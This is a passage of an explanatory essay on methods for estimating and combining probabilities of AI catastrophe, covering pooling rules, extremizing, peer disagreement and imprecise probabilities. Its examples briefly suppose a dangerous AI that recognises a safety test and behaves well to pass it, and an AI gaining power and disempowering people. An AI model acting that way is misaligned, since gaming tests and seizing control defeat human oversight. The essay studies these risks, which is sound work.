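Real people's answers are likely to be correlated. Someone who expects AI to be hard to control may also expect governments to respond badly. The computer picks each answer separately, so it mixes the views of people who disagree about almost everything. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but replacing one of them with Thorstad's 0.1% lowers the product to 0.06%, an estimate that neither man, and possibly no one else, believes.

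Treating disagreement as a distribution has a more basic problem. If half of a group says 1% and half says 90%, it doesn't follow that each estimate has a 50% chance of being right. Everyone could be wrong in the same direction, or one side could have much better reasons than the other. Bates accepts that the results describe the beliefs of a particular community and will be wrong to the extent that the community is.

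The simulation can still show which steps matter most. In Bates's results, people's ability to contain an AI that was trying to take power was one of the best predictors of whether a simulated world was safe. The self-described experts gave a 76% chance that an AI that had gained the power to do a lot of damage would go on to disempower nearly everyone, compared with 57% for the whole group. On most other steps, the experts' answers were much closer to the whole group's.

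### When the argument itself may be wrong

A calculation can also be wrong in ways that its authors haven't thought of. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg proposed a correction for this in "Probing the Improbable", a paper about very small risks such as the chance that a particle collider destroys the Earth. The correction divides the probability into two cases:

probability of catastrophe = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed)

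Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk would then be 1%. The total is

(0.99 × 0.000001) + (0.01 × 0.01) = 0.000101, or about 1 in 10,000

Nearly all of the total risk, about 1 in 10,000, comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. The total would be about the same if the argument's estimate were one in a billion instead of one in a million. An argument can't support a confident estimate of one in a million unless the chance that it is wrong is also very small.

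Good scientists make such errors. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release about as much energy as six million tons of TNT. It released as much as 15 million tons would, because their calculation left out a reaction involving one form of lithium in the bomb, which they had wrongly assumed would not contribute to the explosion.

The correction has a large effect on the lowest estimates of AI risk. If someone's six steps multiply to 0.00002%, but they see a 5% chance that the steps are badly chosen and would put the risk at 1% if they were, their overall estimate should be about 0.05%, which is 2,500 times higher. The correction can also lower a very high estimate. If someone's argument implies a 99% chance of catastrophe, but they see a 10% chance that it is flawed and would put the risk at 20% if it were, their overall estimate should be about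 91%.

The weak point of this correction is the risk assumed if the argument is flawed. In these examples that risk is a guess, and it determines the answer. Someone who thinks AI extinction is absurd might put it at one in a million, and then the correction would hardly change the estimate. People who already allowed for mistakes when estimating each step would also count the same doubt twice if they applied the correction.

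### Models based on capability tests

Some newer risk models start from measurements of what AI systems can do. In 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each model divides an attack into steps from a standard catalogue of hackers' methods. It also includes the number of attackers, how often they try, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do.

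The researchers gave experts the scores of AI models on two tests of hacking ability and asked how a system with those scores would change each factor. They also used language models to simulate more experts. They then combined the estimates in many random draws, as in the Fermi paradox paper, to produce a range of possible damage. The results suggested that AI makes attacks more effective, though the reasons varied by type of attack.

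Models like these are easier to update than Carlsmith's argument because researchers can enter new scores whenever a company releases a more capable system. LEAP's questions about slow and rapid AI progress serve a similar purpose on a larger scale. But someone still has to judge what a test score means outside the test. For example, AI's success on the virology troubleshooting test did not mean it would help novices in the laboratory.

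The SaferAI models also cover particular kinds of attack, and people have decades of experience with cybercrime. Nobody has comparable data for the later steps in Carlsmith's argument, such as whether a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into a permanent loss of human control.

### How well did this work for nuclear reactors?

Engineers have estimated the risk of reactor accidents in steps since the 1970s. They start with a fault, such as a burst pipe, and multiply its frequency by the probability that each safety system fails. A 1975 study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, led by Norman Rasmussen, put the chance of a reactor core melting at about 1 in 20,000 a year.

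By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for a combined 14,500 years or so. At Rasmussen's rate there should have been about 0.7 core meltdowns in that time. But cores had melted in at least three accidents, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. If his rate were right for every reactor, the chance of three or more such accidents would be about 4%.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to Rasmussen, because he studied two American reactors and Chernobyl had a very different Soviet design. Excluding Chernobyl leaves two accidents. At his rate, the chance of at least two is about 16%, so the record is only weak evidence that he was wrong about reactors like the ones he studied. Later assessments often gave much lower risks for newer plants, and the physicist Suvrat Raju argued in 2016 that the accident record is enough to rule out the industry's figures.

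Fukushima also shows what can happen when failures are not independent. Backup generators rarely fail, and those at several reactors are very unlikely to break down on the same day for unrelated reasons. But one tsunami flooded most of Fukushima's generators at once, and three reactor cores melted.

A review panel reported in 1978 that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty in its figures, but that the method was still useful. The team had found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that had worried regulators most. In 1979, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water.

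## How should conflicting estimates be combined?

Carlsmith's reviewers considered the same six premises but reached very different estimates. Forecasters combine such estimates into one number by pooling them, and the choice of pooling formula can change the result by more than a factor of ten.

### Three kinds of average

Suppose five experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.001%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The arithmetic mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by five. The median is the middle answer. The geometric mean of odds is the fifth root of the five odds multiplied together:

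pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × odds₃ × odds₄ × odds₅)^(1/5)

Here that comes to about 1 to 155, a probability of 0.64%. The three rules react very differently if the most sceptical expert becomes more sceptical:

| Lowest estimate | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 12.2% | 1% | 0.64% |
| One in a billion | 12.2% | 1% | 0.10% |
| Zero | 12.2% | 1% | 0% |

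As in the surveys, the arithmetic mean depends mostly on the highest answers. If the expert who answered 50% changed to 90%, the arithmetic mean would rise to 20.2%, but the geometric mean of odds would rise only to 0.99%.

If one expert answers exactly zero, the geometric mean of the odds is also zero, however high the other four estimates are. Several people in the 2022 tournament answered zero. Pooling their forecasts this way would require replacing the zeros with a small number, and the pooled estimate depends on the number chosen. In the example, one in a million would give a pooled estimate of 0.41%, and one in a trillion would give 0.026%.

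### The case for each rule

One argument for the geometric mean of odds concerns new evidence. Suppose one forecaster gives catastrophe 1% and another gives it 10%. They then learn something that both consider ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Someone could pool the forecasts and then adjust the result for the evidence, or adjust each forecast and then pool:

| | Pool first | Adjust first |
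|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 36.8% | 30.9% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 25.1% | 25.1% |

With the geometric mean of odds, it makes no difference whether forecasters update on shared evidence before or after their estimates are pooled, because multiplying everyone's odds by ten also multiplies the pooled odds by ten. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity. Christian Genest proved in 1984 that, under certain conditions, only geometric pooling has it. The median of an odd number of forecasts also has this property on a single yes-or-no question.

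The arithmetic mean gives two answers because the forecaster at 10% had assigned the evidence a higher probability than the forecaster at 1% had, and arguably deserves more weight once it appears. If the weights change in proportion to those probabilities (190 to 109), the mean is 36.8% whether the estimates are averaged before or after updating. The geometric mean keeps the weights fixed, even if one forecaster predicted events much better than the other.

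The arithmetic mean does better when several outcomes make up a larger one. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Each of three experts gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the others. The geometric mean of odds gives every outcome 32.5%, which adds up to only about 97%. Scaling each figure up to 33.3% would fix the total, but then the first outcome's probability would depend on whether anyone had asked about the other two.

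This inconsistency can be much larger for small probabilities. Suppose one expert gives a 10% chance to a catastrophe from the misuse of AI and a 0.1% chance to one from AI escaping control, and another expert gives the reverse. If only one of the two can happen, both experts put the total risk at 10.1%. Pooling the estimates for each catastrophe by the geometric mean of odds gives about 1% for each, or 2.1% in total, roughly a fifth of both experts' total. The arithmetic mean gives 5.05% for each and 10.1% in total.

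If a rule sets the pooled probability of an event using only the probabilities that experts gave to that event, and keeps any figure on which all the experts agree, it must be a weighted or unweighted average of their probabilities. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) cites this result, a 1980 theorem by János Aczél and Carl Wagner.

The rules also differ in how much a bad answer can distort them. One extremely low estimate can lower the geometric mean without limit. Samotsvety estimated the chance that various disasters would kill over a million people in a single year within the next ten years. For an alien invasion, three forecasters answered 0.1%, 0.0001% and 0.00000025%. Their geometric mean of odds was 0.00014%, while the arithmetic mean would have been about 250 times higher. For AI, six forecasters' answers ranged from 1% to 40%, and the gap was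 much smaller, with a geometric mean of 9.7% and an arithmetic mean of 17.3%.

One extremely high estimate distorts the arithmetic mean more than the geometric mean of odds. A comment on *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example in which nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth puts it at 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which would make a cheap ticket an excellent investment. The geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 20 million.

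Another comment gives an example with the same ten numbers in which the high estimate is the one to trust. Ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine consider only the sequence's length and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth has looked up the sequence, found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says 1 in 10.

The median works well for the lottery but very badly for the virus. It doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest estimates are, which protects it from a few wild answers but also means that a minority who know something important can have little effect. In the first example, the median would stay at 1% even if the two most worried experts raised their estimates to 99%.

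### Accuracy on questions with known answers

Pooling estimates usually improves accuracy, whichever rule people use. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, on the resolved questions from the 2022 tournament, the participants' median was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation.

The geometric mean of odds has slightly outperformed the other rules. In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues pooled about 1,300 forecasters' answers to 69 geopolitical questions, and the geometric mean of odds beat both the mean and the median. On 847 resolved Metaculus questions, its Brier score was 0.130, compared with 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the mean. Giving more weight to recent forecasts mattered more than the choice of rule, and improved the mean's score to 0.122.

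These results provide little evidence about very small probabilities, because the Metaculus forecasts ran only from 1% to 99%. When individual forecasts lie between 10% and 90%, the mean and the geometric mean of odds usually differ by no more than three percentage points, so neither rule can score much better than the other. The two rules differ most when the estimates span several orders of magnitude, as estimates of AI catastrophe do.

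On rare events, a rule that gives lower probabilities also looks better until one of the events happens. If experts gave the five estimates in the first example on every question in a set, the geometric mean's 0.64% would get a better logarithmic score than the arithmetic mean's 12.2% only if fewer than about 4% of the events happened. Nobody has the scored forecasts of catastrophes needed to tell whether the share that happen is below that threshold.

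On Metaculus, where forecasters had tended to overestimate how often the answer would be yes, a cruder formula that lowers every pooled forecast did slightly better than the geometric mean of odds. That advantage had disappeared in a later check.

### Matching the rule to the evidence

Sometimes no kind of average is right. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carl each draw one card from a shuffled jack, queen and king, and the highest card wins. Ann looks at her card and says that Carl has a 50% chance of winning, which means she doesn't have the king. Ben looks at his and also says 50%. Carl must therefore have the king, so the two estimates of 50% together imply 100%.

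The right way to combine two estimates depends on how people arrived at them. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out which rule is correct in several situations. The arithmetic mean is right if exactly one of the estimates applies and nobody knows which. In their example, a claim about "Cambridge" has a 30% chance of being true if it refers to the English city and an 80% chance if it refers to the one in Massachusetts. If both readings are equally likely, the overall chance is 55%.

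If two people start at 50% and each finds independent evidence, multiplying their odds gives the correct combined estimate. Two estimates of 80% are odds of 4 to 1 each, which multiply to 16 to 1, or 94%. If both people have seen the same evidence, the answer is still 80%, which is what the geometric mean of their odds gives. The geometric mean is also correct if they have independent evidence but exaggerate it to the same degree, for example by each reporting 16 to 1 when their evidence justifies 4 to 1.

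Tammet and colleagues used simulated bets to measure the cost of choosing the wrong rule. When the evidence was independent, someone who averaged the probabilities would have about 1/478 as much money after 100 rounds as someone who multiplied the odds. When only one of two readings was correct, averaging made money and multiplying the odds lost it.

In that second simulation, the geometric mean of odds did almost as well as averaging, but it would do much worse if the readings were orders of magnitude apart.

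### Extremizing

If experts hold different pieces of evidence, an average of their estimates is too close to 50%, because each expert lacks evidence that the others have. Extremizing corrects for this by moving the pooled estimate further from 50%, usually by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than one. In Satopää and colleagues' 2014 comparison, an extremized geometric mean of odds got the best Brier score. But on the Metaculus questions, raising the odds to the power of 2.5 barely changed the Brier score and worsened the logarithmic score from 0.371 to 0.387.

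For small probabilities, pushing an estimate away from 50% means lowering it. A power of 1.73 would cut the pooled estimate of 0.64% to 0.016%, a fortyfold drop. This adjustment makes sense only if the experts began near 50% and each found separate evidence against a catastrophe.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* shows how much the combined estimate depends on where the experts started. Suppose two experts with independent evidence both arrive at 25%. If both started at 50%, each found evidence against the claim, and the combined estimate is 10%. If both started at 10%, each found evidence for it, and the combined estimate is 50%.

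Neyman and Roughgarden therefore recommend pushing the average away from the experts' shared starting point, or prior, instead of away from 50%:

pooled estimate = prior + factor × (average − prior)

They calculate the factor that gives the best guaranteed accuracy when each additional expert adds less new information than the last, a condition they define precisely. (The card game breaks this condition, since Ben's answer is more informative to someone who has already heard Ann's.) The factor approaches 1.73 for large groups. Applied to the five experts' average of 12.2%, that factor would give about 20% if the prior was 1%, and 6.5% if it was 20%. People who study AI risk have no agreed prior, so they could not agree on whether to raise or lower the average.

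The method also has a modest guarantee. With five experts, picking one estimate at random achieves at least 20% of the improvement over the prior that would be possible with all their evidence. Averaging raises this minimum to about 34%, and extremizing from a known prior raises it to 41%. These figures are based on squared error, which, as with the Brier score, barely distinguishes between tiny probabilities.

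No single factor suits every group, as Neyman and Roughgarden also show. The average needs a large adjustment if the experts' information is independent and none if they all know the same things. People who estimate AI risk are much closer to the second case, because they read many of the same essays, watch the same AI systems improve and often belong to the same few communities. The tournament's participants also discussed their forecasts in teams.

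Treating shared evidence as independent can make a combined estimate far too extreme. Suppose three people start at 1%, read the same essay and move to 5%. Their combined estimate should still be 5%. Someone who assumed that each had found separate evidence would multiply the original odds by 5.2 three times and get 59%.

Dependence also limits how much a large survey can add. If experts are equally accurate and every pair of them has errors with a correlation of r, then

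equivalent number of independent experts = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the correlation between experts' errors is 0.5, pooling a hundred estimates improves accuracy about as much as pooling two independent ones, and pooling a thousand is hardly better. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) distinguish three things that affect a pooled forecast's accuracy: bias, noise and information. Surveying more people is a good way to cancel out noise, such as careless answers, but it doesn't remove a shared bias. It adds information only if the new people know something the others don't.

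### Weighting by past performance

A pool can also give some people more weight than others. For the arithmetic mean, this means multiplying each probability by a weight before adding them up. For the geometric mean of odds, the weights become powers:

pooled odds = odds₁^w₁ × odds₂^w₂, where w₁ + w₂ = 1

Suppose a sceptic says 0.1% and a worried expert says 20%. With equal weights, the geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of 1.6%. Giving the sceptic twice as much weight lowers it to 0.6%, and giving the worried expert twice as much raises it to 3.8%.

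On ordinary questions, there is good reason to favour people with strong records. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu used two seasons of a geopolitical tournament to study how to identify skilled forecasters. They note growing evidence that accurate forecasters tend to stay accurate.

Weighting forecasters by their accuracy on test questions is less helpful for AI catastrophe, because accuracy on the 2022 tournament's short-range questions was almost unrelated to views about long-term risk. The choice of test questions could also affect the result. Questions about AI benchmarks would raise the pooled estimate by favouring the tournament's experts, who were less surprised by AI's progress, while questions about climate technology would lower it by favouring the superforecasters.

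### How far should one person move?

A pooled figure doesn't settle what any individual should believe. Philosophers call this the problem of peer disagreement, where a peer is someone equally well informed and equally good at judging the evidence. In a 2007 example from David Christensen, two friends who are equally reliable at mental arithmetic work out their equal shares of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident, since neither has reason to assume that the other made the mistake.

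This is a conciliatory view. A strict version, which Adam Elga defended in the same year, gives a peer's opinion as much weight as one's own. On a steadfast view, a person may keep their opinion despite the disagreement. Thomas Kelly argued in 2005 that if one person has judged the evidence correctly, a peer's mistake is no reason to abandon the right answer. But whoever made the mistake may feel just as sure of being right. Conciliatory views also have an awkward consequence, since philosophers disagree about them and their supporters therefore seem obliged to become less confident in them.

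In the restaurant example, the friends agree on how to divide a bill, and one of them has made a mistake. The sceptics and the worried group in the 2023 study, however, disagreed about what kinds of argument to trust and which past events to compare AI with. Elga allowed that people in such disputes may not regard each other as peers, because each thinks the other is wrong about many related questions. But that would let each side dismiss the other, and neither has a good enough forecasting record to justify this.

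Someone who wants to meet the other side halfway still has to choose how to average the two estimates. The arithmetic mean of the sceptics' median of 0.12% and the worried group's 20% is about 10%, which would require a sceptic at the median to raise their estimate 84-fold. The geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of 1.7%, which would require a 14-fold increase.

A person who doubts that the other side are peers can give them less than equal weight. If a sceptic at 0.12% sees a 10% chance that the worried group's whole approach is right, and would then accept 20%, their estimate should be

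(0.9 × 0.12%) + (0.1 × 20%) = 2.1%

A sceptic's estimate stays below 1% only if they give the worried group's approach less than about a 4.4% chance of being right. A worried person who gives the sceptics' approach a 10% chance of being right lowers their estimate only from 20% to 18%.

How to combine estimates also depends on why someone is consulting other people's opinions. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, point out that a person may want only the evidence behind another's view and prefer to keep their own prior. The sceptics and the worried group had spent weeks exchanging evidence, so a sceptic who was sure of their own starting assumptions would have had little left to learn from the worried group's 20% estimate. But a sceptic who saw some merit in how the worried group interpreted evidence would still have had a reason to adjust their own estimate.

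### Rival models and noisy readings

The sceptic's calculation treats the two approaches as rival models, one of which is right. Taking a middle value makes more sense when two estimates are noisy readings of the same quantity. If two thermometers in one room show 18 and 22 degrees, for example, the temperature is probably around 20. But if one map puts a village on the north bank of a river and another puts it on the south bank, the village is probably on one of the banks, not midway between them.

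Pettigrew and Weisberg use a coin with an unknown bias to illustrate noisy readings. One person sees 70 heads in 100 flips and another sees 30 heads in a different 100. Together they have seen 100 heads in 200 flips, so the coin is probably close to fair. Averaging their beliefs about the bias gives two peaks, near 30% and 70%, although the combined evidence all but rules out both. Geometric pooling gives one peak at 50%, but with only as much confidence as 100 flips would justify.

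Suppose instead that the coin is equally likely to have come from either of two factories, one making coins with a 30% chance of heads and the other making coins with a 70% chance. The chance of heads on the next flip is still 50%. But if that flip lands heads, the chance for the one after rises to 58%, because the coin now seems more likely to be the 70% kind. For the people who had pooled 200 flips, it would rise only to 50.2%.

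Disagreement about AI catastrophe looks more like the case of the two factories. The risk this century may be close to the sceptics' figure or to the worried group's, depending on whose starting assumptions are right. Few people in either group think 10% is correct. It could still be a fair price for a bet, but someone who knew which model was right would estimate the risk differently.

When models conflict, the safest approach is to work out what each one implies before averaging. Suppose one model gives a 10% risk of catastrophe every year and another gives 0.1%, and they are equally plausible. Averaging the annual risks first gives 5.05% a year, which compounds to a 98% chance of catastrophe by 2100. But the first model implies a chance of almost 100% by 2100 and the second about 7%, so the average is 54%. The 98% figure is too high because it assumes a fixed annual risk of 5.05%, even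 though each year without a catastrophe makes the 0.1% model more likely to be right.

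## When is a range better than a single number?

Pooling the sceptics' and the worried group's estimates can produce a single figure that few people on either side believe. A forecaster can publish a range instead to show this disagreement. But a range such as "1% to 30%" can mean at least four different things, and readers often can't tell which one the forecaster meant.

### Four meanings of "1% to 30%"

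A range may describe how much experts differ. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, for example, the middle half of the answers ran from 1% to 25%, but each researcher could have been quite sure of their own number.

A forecaster might instead mean that they expect their estimate to end up between 1% and 30% if they study AI risk for another year. Carlsmith's argument about predictable worry relies on the rule that a person's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. By that rule, if the forecaster sees a one-in-ten chance of ending up at 30% or more, their estimate today can't be below 3%.

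A model can also produce a range, such as the 1% to 40% Carlsmith got by varying his six premises, or the spread of risks across Bates's simulated worlds. Ranges like these depend on which inputs the modeller varied, and they don't account for the chance that the model itself is wrong.

Finally, someone may think that the evidence rules out very low and very high probabilities but gives no reason to prefer any one value in between. For example, they might take both the long list of past inventions (0.6%) and the great-ape comparison (6.25%) seriously but have no basis for weighting one against the other. They could answer "0.6% to 6%" without naming a central figure.

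### Uncertainty within and between experts

Two ranges can look almost the same even when they measure different things. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked experts what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. Each expert gave a central forecast and a range, with a 25% chance that the true share would fall below the range and a 25% chance that it would fall above it.

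| What the range describes | Range |
|---|---|
| Middle half of the experts' central forecasts | 9% to 30% |
| Median low value and median high value | 9% to 28% |
| Middle half of all the experts' distributions combined | 7.3% to 34.6% |

To get the last row, the researchers fitted a smooth distribution to each expert's three answers and then merged the distributions. They also split the variance, a standard measure of spread, into two parts:

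total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

Across all the questions of this type in LEAP's first three surveys, the experts' own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variance and disagreement between them for 51%. Reporting only the spread of the experts' central forecasts therefore leaves out about half of the variation. Murphy and colleagues warn that the fitted distributions may be less reliable in the tails, because experts gave no values below their 25th percentile or above their 75th.

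The even split doesn't apply to AI catastrophe, which either happens or doesn't, because LEAP's calculation covered quantities such as a share of work hours. If half of a panel gives catastrophe a 0.01% chance and the other half gives it 1%, the same formula attributes only about 0.5% of the variance to disagreement, even though the two estimates differ by a factor of 100. For rare events, the ratio between estimates is a better measure of disagreement.

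A similar calculation can show what experts disagree about. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked for the probability of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and for economic forecasts under each scenario. Most of the disagreement about the long-run economy came from different views of how highly capable AI would affect it, rather than how fast AI would advance.

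The economists' unconditional forecasts were fairly close together, but the range of plausible outcomes was much wider under rapid AI progress. Someone who saw only the unconditional range would underestimate how unsure the economists were about the effects of very capable AI. A range therefore needs to be reported with its conditions, just as a single estimate does.

### When the average is enough

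For a single choice that depends only on whether an event happens, a person can replace a distribution over probabilities with its mean. Suppose Dana thinks the risk of AI catastrophe is either 9% or 11%, and Omar thinks it is either 0.1% or 19.9%. Both consider their two figures equally likely, so both have a credence of 10%. For Omar,

(0.5 × 0.1%) + (0.5 × 19.9%) = 10%

Suppose the catastrophe would do 100 units of harm, and a precaution that would certainly prevent it costs 5 units. Dana and Omar both expect 10 units of harm without the precaution, so both should pay for it. Omar's risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 19.9%, which averages to 10%, so the chance that it is only 0.1% gives him no reason to hesitate.

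The width of the range still affects how far new evidence should move their estimates. Suppose a study produces a result that is four times as likely if the higher figure is right as it is if the lower one is. Dana and Omar should each raise their credence in the higher figure from 50% to 80%. This raises Dana's estimate of the risk to 10.6% and Omar's to 15.9%. An equally strong result in the other direction would lower Dana's estimate to 9.4% and Omar's to 4.1%. Philosophers call an estimate resilient if, like Dana's, it barely changes in response to new evidence.

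Research is also worth more to Omar than to Dana. Suppose a study could reveal the right figure before they decide on the precaution. Dana would pay for the precaution at either 9% or 11%, so the study is worth nothing to her. Omar would skip it if the risk turned out to be 0.1%, saving 5 units but accepting 0.1 units of expected harm. He gives that result a 50% chance, so the study is worth up to 2.45 units to him, or about half the cost of the precaution. But if the precaution cost only 0.05 units, he would buy it whatever the study found, so the study would be worth nothing to him either.

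The mean is not enough when the same unknown risk applies every year. The forecaster then has to compound each estimate of the annual risk over the full period before averaging the results.

### Sets of probabilities

Omar could calculate a mean because he considered his two figures equally likely. Some philosophers think that evidence can be too thin to justify even that judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes their alternative, which represents a person's beliefs with a set of probability functions instead of one. It compares the set to a committee. Each member has an exact credence in every claim, and the committee as a whole represents the person.

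When evidence arrives, each member updates their credences by Bayes' rule. Suppose the members' credences in a catastrophe run from 1% to 30%, and they all treat some new evidence as five times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. The lowest credence rises to 4.8% and the highest to 68%. The range is now wider in percentage points, but the highest odds are still about 42 times the lowest. The odds can get closer together only if members differ about how strong the evidence is.

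The philosopher James Joyce defends using sets of probabilities by separating the balance of evidence (how far it favors a claim) from its weight (how much of it there is). Suppose someone has watched one coin land heads in about half of a hundred tosses and has never seen a second coin tossed. A precise credence in heads would be 50% for both coins, despite the difference in evidence. A set of probabilities can record that difference by giving exactly 50% for the first coin and anything from 0% to 100% for the second.

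Sometimes no precise number seems natural. Adam Elga, who opposes imprecise probabilities, imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to say how confident anyone should be that the next object will be toothpaste. The statistician Peter Walley argued that when there is so little information, we can't expect even the most careful reasoning to reveal a most probable hypothesis.

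The philosopher Isaac Levi stressed that a person with imprecise credences has no exact credence to find. This differs from the case of someone who has an exact credence but can't identify it by introspection, much as they may not know their exact weight.

Having a range of credences also differs from thinking that two things are equally likely. Suppose someone thinks an AI catastrophe is exactly as likely as drawing the ace of spades from a full pack, a 1-in-52 chance. If a friend removes two other cards, the chance of drawing the ace rises to 1 in 50, and they should now think that more likely than the catastrophe. Someone whose credences in a catastrophe range from 1% to 30% couldn't say which was more likely before the friend removed the cards, and still can't.

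Defenders of precise credences reply that a single number can reflect the weight of evidence through its resilience, meaning how little it changes with new evidence. One more toss, for example, should hardly change a person's credence about the familiar coin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this but objects that resilience doesn't justify preferring to bet on the familiar coin, a preference like the one in Ellsberg's urn experiment. That objection will persuade only people who think the preference is rational.

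The case for a range is clearest when someone knows the probability of each part of a scenario but not how the parts are related. If two events have probabilities p and q, the chance that both happen must satisfy

larger of 0 and (p + q − 1) ≤ chance of both ≤ smaller of p and q

The same reasoning applies to longer lists, such as the earlier example of four safeguards that each have a 50% chance of failing. The chance that all four fail could be anywhere from 0% to 50%, and someone who knows nothing about how the failures are connected has no basis for choosing a figure within that range.

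Levi also recommended sets of probabilities for groups that disagree. Suppose one adviser gives two events a one-in-three chance each, another gives them two in three each, and both consider the events independent. Averaging their probabilities gives each event a 50% chance and the pair a 27.8% chance. If the events were independent, the pair would have a 25% chance, so averaging implies a relationship between the events that neither adviser believes in. A set that contains both advisers' views preserves their agreement that the events are independent.

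### Three objections to imprecise probabilities

Learning something can make a range wider, which philosophers call dilation. Suppose every member of a set gives a 10% chance that a new AI system is dangerous, and an 80% chance that a safe system would pass a certain test. Some members give a dangerous system only a 20% chance of passing. Others give it 95%, on the theory that it would recognise the test and behave well. The result then changes their credences in danger as follows:

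| Result | If dangerous systems usually fail | If dangerous systems usually pass |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 2.7% | 11.7% |
| Fail | 30.8% | 2.7% |

The set starts at exactly 10%, and either result widens it into a range. The person knows in advance that seeing the result will make their opinion less definite, which seems a strange effect of free information. Someone who gave the two theories equal weight would instead move to 7.4% after a pass or 19.1% after a fail.

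A defender of ranges can reply that the result is hard to interpret and that the wider range accurately reflects this. Eva and Stern also argue in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that similar losses of opinion are rational under a much broader class of theories, so dilation is not just a side effect of using sets of probabilities.

A set can also be so wide that no evidence will narrow it, a problem known as inertia. It arises when the set must include every credence function compatible with the evidence, a principle described in Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*. Suppose a set includes every possible opinion about a coin, however firmly held, and the coin lands heads 70 times in 100 tosses. Many members now give heads about a 70% chance. But a member that started with the equivalent of a million observed tails still gives heads less than a 0.01% chance, and another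 favours heads just as firmly. More tosses won't help, because the set always includes even firmer opinions.

Bradley (2022) replies in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that inertia is not a problem for a large class of imprecise credences. One way to avoid it is to leave out the opinions that evidence changes least. In a model Walley proposed, each member's starting opinion can count for no more than a fixed number of observations. If that number is two, the range after k heads in n tosses runs from k ÷ (n + 2) to (k + 2) ÷ (n + 2). Before any tosses, the range is 0% to 100%, and 70 heads in 100 tosses narrow it to between 68.6% and 70.6%.

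If we treat each of the 70 years of AI research without a catastrophe as a coin toss, the same model puts next year's risk between 0% and 2.8%. Laplace's rule gives 1.4%, the midpoint. The range better reflects how little we can learn from the record, but it depends on how many observations we let starting opinions count for. If the limit were 20 instead of two, the upper end would be 22%.

Evidence can't settle what the limit should be. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* notes that ways of avoiding inertia seem to create new conflicts with the idea that beliefs should reflect only evidence, which was a main reason for using sets. People who disagree about AI risk would probably also disagree about which opinions to leave out.

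Elga raised a different objection, about bets offered one after another, in his 2010 paper "Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp". Suppose someone's credences that AI will reach some milestone by 2030 range from 1% to 30%. A bookmaker offers them a ticket for $10 that pays $100 if AI reaches the milestone. Whatever they answer, the bookmaker then offers to buy an identical ticket from them for $12.

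Buying the ticket has an expected loss of $9 at a probability of 1%, and selling one has an expected loss of $18 at 30%. On many accounts of imprecise credence, the person may therefore refuse both offers, even though accepting both would make them $2 whether or not AI reaches the milestone. Anyone with a precise credence would accept at least one, since buying is favourable above 10% and selling below 12%.

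One reply is that people should choose a plan for the whole sequence, and refusing both bets is clearly a worse plan than accepting both. Elga responds to such replies that the second bet has the same stakes whatever the person did about the first, so it is unclear why refusing the first should oblige them to accept the second. The objection is strongest against permissive rules for choosing with sets of probabilities. Other rules would require the person to accept one of the bets, though this sometimes means behaving as if they had a precise credence.

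### Does rounding lose information?

Rough ranges and phrases can discard useful information, though people often use them because they worry that an exact figure will seem more reliable than it is. Mellers and colleagues describe a study they conducted with Jeffrey Friedman and others, which analyzed more than 750,000 geopolitical forecasts by over 1,700 people. The researchers divided the probability scale into categories, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category and recalculated the Brier scores.

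Researchers tested rounding forecasts to seven categories because American intelligence analysts use a seven-step scale, from "remote" to "almost certainly". The rounding worsened superforecasters' average scores by 6.1% or 10.4%, depending on where the researchers put the boundaries between categories. For untrained forecasters, the loss was only about 0.5%. Superforecasters also lost accuracy when researchers rounded their forecasts to the nearest 10 percentage points.

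The study can't show whether the difference between 0.1% and 0.01% is informative, because its finest scale had 101 categories, about one percentage point apart. The Brier score is also barely sensitive to such small differences. With seven equal categories, the lowest runs from 0% to about 14%, with a midpoint of 7%. Replacing a forecast of 0.01% with 7% adds only 0.005 to the Brier score if the event doesn't happen, although the new estimate is about 700 times as high.

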